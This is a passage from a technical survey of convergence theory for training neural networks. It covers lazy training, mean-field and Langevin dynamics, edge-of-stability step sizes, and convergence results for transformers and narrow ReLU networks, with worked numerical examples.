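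The smallest example has two weights, output $\alpha vw$ and label 1. Training starts at $v=1$, $w=0$, where the output is zero and the kernel $v^2+w^2$ is 1. Gradient flow keeps $v^2-w^2=1$ and ends where $vw=1/\alpha$, so the kernel ends at $\sqrt{1+4/\alpha^2}$. Under the linear approximation, $v$ stays at 1 and $w$ ends at $1/\alpha$.

| Scale $\alpha$ | Distance the weights move | Kernel at the end | Final $w$ | Final $w$ in the linear model |
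|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 20.0 | 3.08 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 2.24 | 0.786 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.02 | 0.0995 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 1.0002 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |

All four runs reach zero loss. At $\alpha=100$ the kernel changes by 0.02%, so the run is lazy. At $\alpha=0.1$ the kernel grows twentyfold, which makes training faster than the linear model predicts.

A rough ratio indicates whether a model will be lazy. To remove an error of size $\|e\|$, the weights must move about $\|e\|/\|J\|$. If $\|h''\|$ is the size of the second derivatives, the Jacobian changes along the way by a share of about

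$$\frac{\|e\|\,\|h''\|}{\|J\|^2}.$$

If the starting output is zero, scaling the output by $\alpha$ divides this ratio by $\alpha$. Width has a similar effect in a smooth two-layer network with the factor $1/\sqrt m$, because $\|h''\|$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$ while $\|J\|$ stays about the same size. With many examples, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue replaces $\|J\|^2$, which is why the proofs need width that grows with $n$.

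The specially scaled initialisations of Nguyen and of Bombari and colleagues work for the same reason. Bombari and colleagues need only $\sqrt n$ neurons partly because they use a very large output scale in place of width.

### What the lazy theorems explain

In these proofs, the weights move only a short distance relative to their starting length. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi bound the whole training path by order $\sqrt n$, while the starting weight vector has length about $\sqrt{md}$, which is at least of order $n$. For 50,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the weights move by less than half a percent of their starting length. In the deep networks of Allen-Zhu and colleagues, the movement falls as $1/\sqrt m$ for fixed data and depth. Their bound on the relative change of the kernel is proportional to the cube root of the movement, so it falls only as $m^{-1/6}$, and reducing it tenfold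 takes a million times as many neurons.

Training a lazy network only changes how it combines a fixed set of random features, so the network does not learn new ones. These features are the gradients of its output at the starting weights. This is equivalent to a kernel method, which makes predictions from a fixed measure of similarity between examples. In a two-layer ReLU network, each neuron contributes a copy of the input if its random starting weights make it active on that input, and zero otherwise. Training hardly changes which inputs activate each neuron, so the neurons do not adapt to useful patterns in the data.

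Chizat and colleagues found that standard convolutional networks for image recognition perform worse when they train in the lazy regime. They conclude that lazy training is unlikely to explain neural networks' successes on difficult high-dimensional tasks. A follow-up proof cited by Allen-Zhu and colleagues also supports this view, showing that three-layer residual networks can efficiently learn some functions that no kernel method can learn as efficiently.

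These results concern accuracy on new data, and a lazy network can still reach zero training loss. But they also weaken the lazy regime as an explanation of training. If ordinary networks perform better because their features change, their weights must leave the region where the proofs control the gradient, so the proofs do not explain why the training loss still falls to zero.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that training in practice often leaves the region their theorem covers. They trained VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and plotted the loss around the weights at six points between epochs 5 and 160 (an epoch is one pass through the data). Each plot covers the gradient direction and the direction of most negative curvature. At every point, the gradient was large enough that following it lowered the loss, without any need to search for negative curvature. This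 suggests that some of the good behaviour continues outside the lazy region, although two-dimensional slices cannot rule out obstacles in other directions.

The theorems hold for arbitrary labels, so they show that non-convexity alone does not make training intractable. But the proofs rely on enough width or scale to make the loss almost convex along the training path, so we learn little from them about how gradient descent behaves when the loss is strongly non-convex.

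Wide networks do not always train lazily. If the network's output is scaled by $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$, $\|J\|^2$ and $\|h''\|$ both shrink like $1/m$, so the ratio stays of order 1 at any width. The neurons then move substantially even in an infinitely wide network.

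## The mean-field limit and training with noise

In 2018 several groups analysed two-layer networks whose output is divided by the number of neurons $m$ instead of by $\sqrt m$. They described the network by the distribution of its neurons and studied how that distribution changes during training in the mean-field limit, where $m$ goes to infinity.

### A loss that is convex in the distribution

Write $u=(a,w)$ for all the weights of one neuron and $\Phi(u;x)=a\,\sigma(w^\top x)$ for its output. The network is an average over its neurons:

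$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^m\Phi(u_r;x)=\int\Phi(u;x)\,d\mu(u),$$

where the distribution $\mu$ puts a mass of $1/m$ on each neuron. The output is linear in $\mu$, so the squared loss is convex in $\mu$, although it is not convex in the weights. Swapping two neurons, which breaks convexity in the weights, leaves the distribution unchanged.

Gradient descent can get stuck despite convexity in $\mu$ because it can only move the neurons that already exist. Moving in a straight line from one distribution to another instead removes neurons in one place and creates them elsewhere.

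The following function shows where new neurons would help:

$$\psi_\mu(u)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)\,\Phi(u;x_i).$$

The function $\psi_\mu(u)$ is the rate at which the loss changes when a small mass of neurons is added at $u$. Under gradient flow, with time sped up by a factor of $m$, a neuron at $u$ moves with velocity $-\nabla\psi_\mu(u)$. This function is the same for all the neurons and changes as they move.

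If no small movement of the neurons lowers the loss to first order, then $\nabla\psi_\mu=0$ at every neuron. A global minimum also requires $\psi_\mu$ to be zero at every neuron and non-negative everywhere else. A bad stationary point therefore has a region where $\psi_\mu$ is negative that contains no neurons. In the earlier example with dead neurons and the training points $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, $\psi_\mu(a,w)=-2.5\,aw$ for $w>0$. New neurons with positive $a$ and $w$ would lower the loss, but every existing neuron has $w<0$.

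### A global guarantee without a rate

Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, prove that if $m$ neurons start at independent random positions, their distribution follows a deterministic flow as $m\to\infty$. They then show that the flow ends at a global minimum under these conditions:

- **Convexity.** The loss is a smooth convex function of the network's output, such as the squared error.
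- **Homogeneity.** Multiplying all of a neuron's weights by $\lambda>0$ multiplies its output by $\lambda^2$. This holds for a ReLU neuron when both layers train.
- **Coverage.** The starting distribution surrounds the origin, so that every path from a small sphere around the origin to a large one meets it. A uniform distribution on a sphere qualifies, but no finite set of neurons does.
- **Regularity.** The neuron's output is differentiable in its weights with a locally Lipschitz derivative, and a technical condition excludes some pathological landscapes.
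- **Convergence.** The flow converges to some distribution.

Suppose, for contradiction, that the limit $\mu$ is not a global minimum. Then $\psi_\mu$ is negative at some point. By homogeneity, $\psi_\mu(\lambda u)=\lambda^2\psi_\mu(u)$, so $\psi_\mu$ is negative along a ray from the origin and in a cone of directions around it. Choose the cone so that $\psi_\mu=-\eta$ for unit vectors on its edge and $\psi_\mu<-\eta$ for those inside. At the edge, the downhill direction points into the cone, so neurons cannot leave through the sides. A neuron inside the cone at distance $r$ from the origin moves outwards at a speed of about $2\eta r$ or more. Its distance from the origin therefore grows exponentially, so the flow cannot converge to $\mu$.

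This argument requires some neurons in the cone, and the coverage condition guarantees them. The flow moves neurons continuously and leaves any at the origin fixed, so a surface of neurons surrounding the origin cannot tear or pass through it in finite time. Neurons therefore remain in every direction at every finite time, although the cone may contain very few.

ReLU networks with ordinary weights do not meet the regularity condition because ReLU has a kink at zero. Chizat and Bach's ReLU result instead uses a network in which each neuron has a fixed output sign and each input weight is a trainable number squared, with its original sign kept. They also cover sigmoid networks, provided that the output weights start at zero and the hidden weights cover all possible values. The sigmoid result also requires a condition on very large weights that nobody can check in advance.

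The theorem gives no convergence rate and no bound on the width, so the flow could take arbitrarily long and a finite network might need arbitrarily many neurons to follow it. Chizat and Bach could not rule out that the flow fails to converge at all, though they regard this as unlikely in practice. The proofs for lazy networks do give explicit rates and widths, but only for neurons that barely move.

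Their small experiments suggest that modest widths can be enough. In a ReLU problem with two-dimensional neurons and a teacher of four neurons, training failed with 5 student neurons and succeeded with 10 and with 100. They also compared this method with fixing the neurons on a grid and training only the output weights, which is a convex problem. A grid with ten values per weight needs $10^{20}$ neurons if each neuron has 20 weights. When the neurons could move, training needed only slightly more than the minimum number on several synthetic problems.

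### How long a finite network follows the limit

At initialization, the output of a network of $m$ independent random neurons differs from that of the infinite network by about $1/\sqrt m$. During training, the neurons influence each other through the shared landscape, so they do not stay exactly independent. If they stay nearly independent, a property called "propagation of chaos", the finite network stays close to the infinite one.

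At time $t$, the standard bound on the squared difference in outputs is of order $e^{Lt}/m$ times a polynomial in the number of inputs $d$. Here $m$ is the number of neurons and $L$ measures how fast the gradient can change. With $L=1$, keeping the bound at its initial value until time 20 requires about 490 million times as many neurons. The bound assumes that small differences grow exponentially throughout training, as they do near a strict saddle.

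Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, replace the exponential in the standard bound with a polynomial in $d$ and $t$ for some teacher-student problems. They fix the student neurons at length 1 and train only their directions. The main assumptions are that the landscape is strongly convex for a neuron close to a teacher neuron, and that moving one neuron slightly has little effect on the others on average. These hold for some targets that depend on the input through a single unknown direction. Finding that direction takes a time of order $d^{k/2}$, where $k\ge4$ measures how weak the signal is at the start. For $k=4$ and $d=100$, this is about 10,000, so the standard bound would contain a factor of $e^{10{,}000L}$. Glasgow and colleagues prove that a number of neurons and examples polynomial in $d$ is enough.

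A bound that holds for all time appears in Glasgow and Bruna (2026), *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*. They pair each neuron of the finite network with a twin that starts at the same weights but moves as it would in the infinite network. The differences $\Delta_t$ between the neurons and their twins obey, up to smaller terms,

$$\frac{d\Delta_t}{dt}=D_t\Delta_t-H_t\Delta_t+\text{an error of order }\frac1{\sqrt m}.$$

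The matrix $H_t$ is positive semidefinite, so it only damps the differences. The differences can grow only through $D_t$, which contains the downward curvature of $\psi_\mu$ at each neuron. This curvature is an average of the network's errors times bounded quantities, so its size is at most a constant $C$ times $\sqrt{L_t}$, where $L_t$ is the loss of the infinite network at time $t$. As the loss falls, the curvature shrinks and the differences stop growing.

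Over the whole run, the differences grow by a factor of at most $\exp\bigl(C\int_0^\infty\sqrt{L_t}\,dt\bigr)$. If $L_t=(1+t)^{-4}$, the integral is 1 and the factor is $e^C$. If $L_t=(1+t)^{-1}$, the integral is infinite. When the loss decays as a power of $t$, the integral is finite only if the loss falls faster than $t^{-2}$.

The constant error term can still push the neurons away from their twins by a distance of order $t/\sqrt m$, but the largest drift is in directions that hardly affect the output. Glasgow and Bruna control the outputs up to a time of order $m^{1/6}$. After that, the finite network's loss stays near the low value it has reached because it never rises.

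If the infinite network's loss falls like $t^{-c}$ with $c>2$, the squared difference between the finite and infinite networks' outputs is of order $m^{-\min(c,6)/6}$ at all times, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on $d$. For $c\ge6$ this is $1/m$, the same rate as at the start. Similar bounds hold for finite step sizes and finite samples. Reaching a loss of $\epsilon$ then takes a number of neurons, examples and steps polynomial in $d/\epsilon$.

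For $c=6$ and the smallest constants that the theorem allows, the bound contains a factor of $e^{50}\approx5\times10^{21}$. This factor also grows exponentially with the length of any early plateau, so the plateau can last only for a time of order $\log d$. The theorem assumes that the activations are smooth, the output weights are fixed and the infinite network converges quickly.

Glasgow and Bruna tested the convergence condition on ReLU networks with 32,768 neurons. With 128 inputs, the integral of $\sqrt{L_t}$ levelled off for all four targets they tried. With two inputs, it kept growing for the least smooth target, although the loss still approached zero. They note that the loss on many practical tasks falls more slowly than $t^{-2}$. They also cite a 2026 proof of polynomial convergence rates for infinitely wide ReLU networks, but it applies only near the solution and for sufficiently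 smooth target distributions.

### Mean-field Langevin dynamics

Adding noise to training can give a convergence rate, which Chizat and Bach's theorem does not. Langevin dynamics is gradient flow with continuous Gaussian noise of variance $2/\beta$ per unit of time in every weight, usually combined with weight decay. Here $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, so a large $\beta$ means little noise. In mean-field Langevin dynamics, every neuron of a very wide network receives its own independent noise. The noise spreads the neurons over all possible weights, so the initial weights no longer have to cover every direction.

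The distribution of neurons then follows the gradient flow of the free energy

$$F_\beta(\mu)=L(\mu)+\frac1\beta\int\mu\log\mu,$$

where $L(\mu)$ includes the weight decay. The second term is large when the neurons are concentrated in a small region. Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, review the known rates. In the infinite-width limit, Chizat and, separately, Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki proved in 2022 that the free energy converges linearly:

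$$F_\beta(\mu_t)-\min F_\beta\le e^{-2\rho_\beta t/\beta}\bigl(F_\beta(\mu_0)-\min F_\beta\bigr).$$

Here $\rho_\beta$ is the constant in a log-Sobolev inequality, which is a PL inequality for distributions.

The known lower bounds on $\rho_\beta$ shrink exponentially as $\beta$ grows, because noise takes longer to carry neurons over barriers in the landscape. If a barrier of height $h$ separates two valleys, a neuron crosses it after a time of about $e^{\beta h}$. For $h=1$, this is about 22,000 when $\beta=10$ and 490 million when $\beta=20$. The distribution cannot reach its equilibrium until enough neurons have crossed.

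Reaching a low loss still requires less noise, because the minimiser of the free energy does not minimise the loss. The excess loss is of order $1/\beta$, so halving it requires doubling $\beta$, which squares the time needed to cross a barrier. Reducing the noise gradually removes the excess in theory, but the proven schedule lowers the noise like $1/\log t$, and the excess then falls like $\log\log t/\log t$. Ignoring constants, this is 0.19 at time $10^6$ and 0.12 at time $10^{12}$.

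Finite width is less of a problem here. According to Tsipory and colleagues, a later proof by Nitanda and colleagues shows that finite width adds an error of order $1/m$, which stays bounded for all time and does not depend on $\rho_\beta$.

### Noise that keeps the kernel well conditioned

Mean-field theory mostly covers networks with two or three layers. Tsipory and colleagues use Langevin dynamics to prove a result for networks of any fixed depth with ordinary starting weights. They avoid the log-Sobolev constant by tracking the tangent kernel.

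Their networks have one output, hidden layers of $m$ neurons, and a smooth activation such as tanh that is bounded in the last hidden layer. The inputs have equal length, the labels are bounded but otherwise arbitrary, and the data satisfy a separation condition on the first layer's features. The weights start as independent Gaussians with density $p_0$, and $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of their inverse variances. Training follows

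$$d\theta=-\nabla L(\theta)\,dt-\frac1\beta\Lambda\theta\,dt+\sqrt{\frac2\beta}\,dB_t,$$

where $\theta$ contains all the weights and $B_t$ is Brownian motion. The strength of the weight decay is no accident. Without the loss, it would balance the noise exactly and the weights would keep their starting distribution forever. With the loss, the equilibrium distribution is proportional to $e^{-\beta L(\theta)}p_0(\theta)$.

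**Comparing training with the start.** By a form of the second law of thermodynamics, the distribution of the weights never moves further from its equilibrium during training. Since the equilibrium is a reweighted version of the start, the distribution also stays comparable to the start. If some set of weights has probability $\delta$ at the start, its probability at any later time is at most

$$\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{p_0}e^{2(\alpha-1)\beta L}\bigr)^{\frac1{2\alpha}}\;\delta^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}}\qquad\text{for every }\alpha>1 .$$

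If $e^L$ has a moderate average at the start, choosing $\alpha=1+1/(2\beta)$ makes the first factor a constant and the second $\delta^{1/(2\beta+1)}$. So an event that is rare enough at the start stays rare, however far the individual weights move.

With $\beta=100$, and ignoring the first factor, an event must have a starting probability of $10^{-402}$ for the bound to stay at 1%.

The network must be wide enough that its tangent kernel is unlikely to have a small eigenvalue. Tsipory and colleagues prove that, for data with fixed separation, the probability of a small eigenvalue at initialisation is at most about $e^{-cm/(n\log n)}$ for a constant $c$. This bound raised to the power $1/(2\beta+1)$ is small only if $m$ is much larger than $\beta n\log n$, so training with less noise requires more neurons.

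When the kernel is well conditioned, the PL inequality holds and the gradient lowers the loss. The expected training loss then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}L(\theta_t)\le\bigl(\mathbb{E}L(\theta_0)-L_\infty\bigr)e^{-c'mt/n}+L_\infty,$$

where $c'$ is a constant. The rate does not depend on the noise level. The floor $L_\infty$ is positive because the noise never stops. The table gives the requirements for a floor of $\epsilon$, without constants and logarithms.

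| Hidden layers | Floor due to noise | Inverse temperature | Width | Neurons per layer for 50,000 examples and $\epsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $n/\beta$ | $n/\epsilon$ | $n^2/\epsilon$ | $2.5\times10^{10}$ |
| Several | $n^2/\beta$ | $n^2/\epsilon$ | $n^3/\epsilon$ | $1.25\times10^{15}$ |

According to the paper's own comparison, proofs without noise need widths of order only $n^{5/3}$ for one hidden layer and $n^2$ for deep networks with similar starting weights. The new proof's advantage is that it does not confine the weights to a small region.

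**Why the noise cannot be much stronger.** A floor below 1 requires $\beta$ of at least order $n$, and Tsipory and colleagues argue that no proof for arbitrary labels can allow slower growth. Harel and colleagues had shown that, under similar assumptions, the average loss on new data exceeds the training loss by at most about $\sqrt{\beta L_0/(2n)}$, where $L_0$ is the starting loss. If $\beta$ grew more slowly than $n$, this gap would vanish for large $n$, so a network that fitted random labels would also predict random labels on new data, which is impossible.

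For one hidden layer, the loss can still reach zero if the noise stops after a fixed time and training continues with gradient flow. With $\beta$ of order $n$, $m$ of order $n^2$ and far fewer than $\sqrt n$ inputs, the probability of this tends to 1 as $n$ grows.

### Does the network leave the lazy regime?

The proof allows the weights to move far, but does not rule out lazy training. Tsipory and colleagues tested this on ten small images of digits, using one hidden layer of 160,000 tanh neurons. They trained the network at three noise levels, from $\beta=100$ to $\beta=1{,}000$, and without noise. With noise, the Jacobian turned substantially away from its starting direction. The loss levelled off at values proportional to $1/\beta$, as the theorem predicts. In a network with three hidden layers of 10,000 neurons, the Jacobian moved much faster.

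They interpret the movement as evidence that training leaves the lazy regime, but their other measurements are less clear. When they trained the network and its linear approximation with the same noise, the two weight vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine distance of about $10^{-6}$. The network did reach a lower loss than the linear model when the noise was strong enough.

A change in the Jacobian also does not mean that the network learns useful features. Even without a loss, noise and weight decay would gradually replace the starting weights with fresh random values, which would change the Jacobian. The proof only shows that training preserves properties that random weights already have, and Tsipory and colleagues acknowledge that it may be poorly suited to features that depend on the labels.

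Their method also fails under mean-field scaling. When the output is divided by $m$, one term of the floor is small only if $\beta$ is at least of order $nm$. But the width $m$ must be at least of order $\beta n$, so it would have to be at least of order $n^2m$, which is impossible for large $n$.

### Different jobs for noise

Perturbed gradient descent needs only enough noise to leave the thin stuck region around a saddle, so weaker noise slows it only a little. If the component along the escape direction grows by 1% per step, noise ten times weaker delays the escape by about 231 steps.

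In the proof by Tsipory and colleagues, noise helps only by keeping the distribution of the weights comparable to the initial one, where the kernel is almost always well conditioned and bad critical points are therefore rare. Noise also adds the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, divided by $\beta$, to their equation for the expected loss. At a saddle with enough negative curvature this sum is negative, so noise lowers the loss. The proof ignores this possible benefit and bounds the term as an increase in the loss, which becomes part of the floor.

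In the example above, halving the noise adds a few dozen steps per saddle for perturbed gradient descent. For mean-field Langevin dynamics, it can square the waiting time at a barrier. In the theorem for deep networks, it leaves the convergence rate unchanged but doubles the required width.

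## Deep networks, transformers and the optimisers used in practice

The theorems so far assume step sizes, architectures and losses that suit the proofs. Practitioners mostly train deep networks with large steps, adaptive optimisers such as Adam and a classification loss, each of which violates some assumption.

### Step sizes at the edge of stability

The descent lemma guarantees a falling loss only if the largest Hessian eigenvalue, called the sharpness, stays below $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Above this limit, gradient descent diverges on a quadratic. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues showed that when training uses all the examples at every step, the sharpness typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there. The loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. They called this regime the edge of stability.

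Min, MacDonald and Vidal, in *On the Convergence, Implicit Bias, and Edge of Stability of Gradient Descent*, review work on why such large steps give faster convergence, and mention a self-stabilisation mechanism that Damian, Nichani and Lee described in 2022. When the weights oscillate across a valley with growing amplitude, the third derivatives of the loss push them towards flatter regions. Under strong assumptions about the loss, Damian et al. proved that training stays close to gradient descent restricted to the region with sharpness at most $2/\eta$.

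The toy loss $\frac12(vw-1)^2$ shows the effect in one line of algebra. With $e=vw-1$, a gradient step changes the imbalance $v^2-w^2$ to

$$(v^2-w^2)(1-\eta^2e^2).$$

Gradient flow keeps the imbalance constant, but finite steps shrink it whenever the error is nonzero. At a zero-loss point, the sharpness is $v^2+w^2=\sqrt{(v^2-w^2)^2+4}$, so a smaller imbalance means a flatter minimum. The table shows gradient descent from $v=2.3$, $w=0.45$ with step size 0.4, so $2/\eta=5$.

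| Step | Size of the error | Loss | Sharpness of the zero-loss point with the same imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.035 | 0.0006 | 5.47 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.017 | 5.40 |
| 17 | 0.38 | 0.073 | 5.00 |
| 26 | 0.12 | 0.007 | 4.53 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 4.50 |

The loss grows more than a hundredfold, peaks when the sharpness has fallen to 5, and then goes to zero. Nothing in this example drives the sharpness back up, but in real networks it tends to keep rising, which is why training stays near the limit.

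When the errors are small, the sharpness approximately equals the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel, divided by $n$ if the loss is an average. A lazy network has a nearly constant kernel and so a nearly constant sharpness. A run whose sharpness rises substantially to reach $2/\eta$ has therefore left the regime that the wide-network proofs describe. The strict-saddle theorem of Musat and Boumal holds for almost every step size, including large ones, but it assumes that the run converges, and convergence is the harder part to prove at the edge of stability.

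### A theorem that covers transformers

Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, proves convergence for a wide family of deep networks without keeping the weights near their start. The networks are stacks of residual blocks, and they include pre-normalised transformers. A transformer processes a sequence of vectors, called tokens. It alternates attention blocks, which mix information between tokens, with feedforward blocks, which are two-layer networks applied to each token. Pre-normalised means that the network rescales the input to each block. The theorem assumes squared loss and the following:

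- The $n$ inputs come from a joint distribution with a density. The labels are arbitrary.
- Every block is analytic and grows at most polynomially, along with its derivatives. Softmax attention, layer normalisation and the smooth activations GELU, SiLU and tanh qualify, but the ReLU does not.
- At least one layer has enough weights to give the network a full-rank Jacobian. For a transformer, Wang asks for more than $nd$ hidden neurons in the last feedforward block, where $d$ is the dimension of the data.

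Feedforward blocks usually have about four hidden neurons per dimension, so a standard transformer meets the width condition for at most three examples. The condition is probably stricter than necessary. The proof selects $n$ hidden neurons and shows that their outputs on the $n$ examples are linearly independent, so a width of about $n$ appears to be enough.

Under these assumptions, for almost every data set and starting point, gradient descent reaches a point where the gradient norm is at most a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$. The step size must be at most $(2-\delta)/\ell$ and at most 1, where $\ell$ bounds the smoothness along the path and $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 2. The theorem also excludes finitely many step sizes and allows an arbitrarily small rescaling of the blocks. Until the gradient is that small, the loss satisfies

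$$L(\theta_k)\le\prod_{s=0}^{k-1}\Bigl(1-\eta\bigl(1-\tfrac{\eta\ell}{2}\bigr)\frac{2\mu_s}{n}\Bigr)L(\theta_0),$$

where $\mu_s$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel at step $s$.

To show that every $\mu_s$ is positive, Wang uses the fact that an analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. The determinant of the kernel is analytic in the weights, so the weights that make the kernel rank-deficient form a set of zero volume. As in the 2016 proof about strict saddles, the starting points that land on this set after $k$ steps also have zero volume, and so does their union over all $k$.

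However, a product of factors below 1 need not go to zero. If the factors were $1-\frac14$, $1-\frac19$, $1-\frac1{16}$ and so on, the loss bound would fall at every step but level off at half its starting value. The lazy-training proofs avoid this by showing that the smallest eigenvalue stays above a fixed positive number, but Wang's proof has no such bound.

The descent lemma already guarantees a small gradient when the smoothness constant is known in advance. What is new here is that $\ell$ is finite without a global Lipschitz assumption, because the weights stay in a ball around some stationary point $\theta^*$. Its radius $R$ satisfies

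$$R^2=\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|^2+\max\Bigl\{\frac{4\rho+2}{\delta},0\Bigr\}L(\theta_0).$$

The theorem requires $\langle\nabla L(\theta),\theta-\theta^*\rangle\ge-\rho\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2$ at every point in the ball where the gradient norm exceeds $\varepsilon$. The constant $\rho$ measures how strongly gradient steps can point away from $\theta^*$. Every smooth loss satisfies the inequality with $\rho=R/\varepsilon$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

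But the default value requires many steps. With a starting loss and distance of 1, $\delta=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the equation gives a radius of about 400. If the curvature grows like the square of the weights, the safe step size is around $6\times10^{-6}$, and the run may need three billion steps.

Wang also estimates the step size for a standard random start, under further assumptions about the architecture. Let $r$ be the largest value of $\min(\text{rows}, \text{columns})$ over all weight matrices. The allowed step size is at least of order $(1+\sqrt{r\cdot\text{depth}})^{-q}$ for an unspecified power $q$. Unlike the step sizes in many lazy-training proofs, this bound does not shrink as hidden layers widen. With $r=768$ and 12 layers, raising $q$ by 1 divides the bound by about 97. The theorem covers only step sizes that make the loss fall at every step, so it does not cover training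 at the edge of stability. It also leaves out random batches, Adam and learning-rate schedules.

### Can training end in the excluded set?

Wang's other main theorem is that every stationary point outside a zero-volume set of weights is a global minimum with zero loss. This follows from the rank argument in the wide-network proofs. A stationary point that is not a global minimum must have a rank-deficient Jacobian, and the excluded set contains all weights where the Jacobian is rank-deficient.

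We can conclude little from this alone about where training ends. The critical points of any non-constant analytic function together have zero volume, so excluding a zero-volume set can exclude every saddle and spurious minimum. Gradient descent could still converge to the excluded set from outside. Wang notes this possibility, and it happens in a small network in the same family.

Consider the network

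$$f(x)=\theta\Bigl(x+c+\sum_{r=1}^m v_r\,\mathrm{GELU}(w_rx+b_r)\Bigr)$$

with $m\ge4$ neurons, trained on the examples $(-1,-1)$, $(0,3)$ and $(1,1)$. Set $\theta=c=1$, every $w_r=b_r=0$ and every $v_r>0$. GELU is zero at zero, so the network computes $x+1$, which is the best straight-line fit. Its errors are $1$, $-2$ and $1$, as in the earlier sigmoid example, and its loss is 1, although the network is large enough to fit all three points exactly.

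The argument from that example also applies here. Changing the line cannot lower the loss, and small changes to the neurons can only bend the output the wrong way, because GELU curves upwards near zero. So this is a spurious local minimum at every width. The same construction, with suitable signs for the $v_r$, works for almost any three points.

As happens near the sigmoid minimum, gradient flow converges to a point with loss 1 from a set of starting points with positive volume, and so does gradient descent with small steps. Almost every such run stays outside the excluded set at every finite step, but $\mu_s$ shrinks towards zero and the limit lies inside the excluded set.

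Analytic losses are twice differentiable, so Musat and Boumal's theorem implies that, for almost every starting point and step size, gradient descent does not converge to a strict saddle. It could still converge to a spurious local minimum or a degenerate saddle, and no one has yet proved how often this happens for a transformer with a standard random start.

### Transformers that reach zero loss

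Results with a definite rate exist for simpler transformers. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections*, study one attention block with a single head (one set of attention weights), followed by a feedforward block and an output matrix $W_U$, without normalisation. From a suitable start, each step of size $\mu$ multiplies the squared loss by at most $1-\mu\alpha$, where

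$$\alpha=\tfrac1{16}\,\sigma_{\min}^2(W_U)\,\sigma_{\min}^2(\Phi)$$

at the start of training, and $\Phi$ lists the hidden neurons' outputs on all the tokens. This is a local result, and Qin and colleagues leave the choice of starting weights to earlier work.

The formula explains why residual connections help. With random weights and a large query and key dimension, attention gives every token the same weight. Each token then becomes the same average, so the attention output has rank 1. The feedforward block receives identical vectors, and $\alpha$ drops to zero. A residual connection adds the original tokens back, which restores full rank if the input has it.

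The bound is useful for arbitrary labels only if the hidden outputs of different tokens are linearly independent, which requires at least as many neurons as there are tokens in the training set. For 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens, this requires at least 100,000 neurons. When Qin and colleagues estimate $\alpha$ for Gaussian weights, they assume that the output matrix maps tokens of dimension $d$ to at least $4d$ coordinates. The predictions then form a matrix of rank at most $d$, so no choice of weights can fit labels of higher rank.

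*Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* studies attention-only networks with infinitely many layers and heads. Let $\lambda_0$ be the smallest eigenvalue of a tangent kernel for attention at the start of training, averaged over depth. If the starting loss is below $C\lambda_0^3/n^3$, gradient flow converges to a global minimum, and the loss falls at least as fast as $e^{-C\lambda_0t/n}$, where the constant $C$ depends on the size of the starting weights. The bound does not depend on the number of tokens.

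The condition on the starting loss is strict, since $n^3$ is $1.25\times10^{14}$ for 50,000 examples. The analysis of when $\lambda_0$ is positive focuses on networks whose value matrices, which set what each head adds to a token, start at zero. Such a network leaves every token unchanged, so its starting loss is the distance between inputs and targets. In this case, the theorem covers only targets that are nearly equal to the inputs.

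### Narrow ReLU networks on special data

Two-layer ReLU networks can reach zero loss with few neurons when the training examples interact weakly. In *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025) train both layers by gradient flow and prove that $4\log(n/\epsilon)$ neurons are enough for $n$ such examples, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. For 1,000 examples and at most a 1% chance of failure, this is 47 neurons. The result holds at any scale of the starting weights, so it does not depend on lazy training.

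The proof generalises the earlier argument for two perpendicular inputs, where each example needs one neuron that starts active on it and has an output weight of the right sign. With $n$ examples and $m$ neurons, the probability that some example lacks such a neuron is at most $n(3/4)^m$, which gives the logarithm in the width bound. If the inputs are nearly perpendicular, the strongest such neuron for each example stays active throughout training because updates from the other examples are too weak to switch it off. As long as every example has an active neuron, the PL inequality holds along the path, with a constant of order $1/n$.

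For inputs of length 1 and labels of $\pm1$, the result requires the matrix of inner products between different inputs to have norm below $1/\sqrt n$. With 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, a single pair of inputs at an angle below 89.7 degrees violates this condition. Random inputs satisfy it when their dimension is at least of order $n^2$, which is 2.5 billion for 50,000 examples. In that many dimensions, linear regression can fit any labels.

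The other assumption is that each output weight starts at least as large, in absolute value, as the norm of its neuron's input weights. Gradient flow then never changes the output weight's sign. Default initialisations rarely satisfy this condition, and Dana and colleagues give an example where training without it fails to fit the data.

A linear target looks easier, since $\sigma(z)-\sigma(-z)=z$ means that two ReLU neurons can represent it exactly. Yet the landscape is degenerate. Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, consider the network $v_1\sigma(w_1^\top x)-v_2\sigma(w_2^\top x)$ with $v_1,v_2>0$, Gaussian inputs and the target $a^\top x$. For the average loss over the distribution, the critical points are the global minima, where $v_1w_1=a$ and $v_2w_2=-a$, and a continuum of non-strict saddles with

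$$v_1w_1=(c+1)a,\qquad v_2w_2=ca,\qquad c>0\ \text{ or }\ c<-1 .$$

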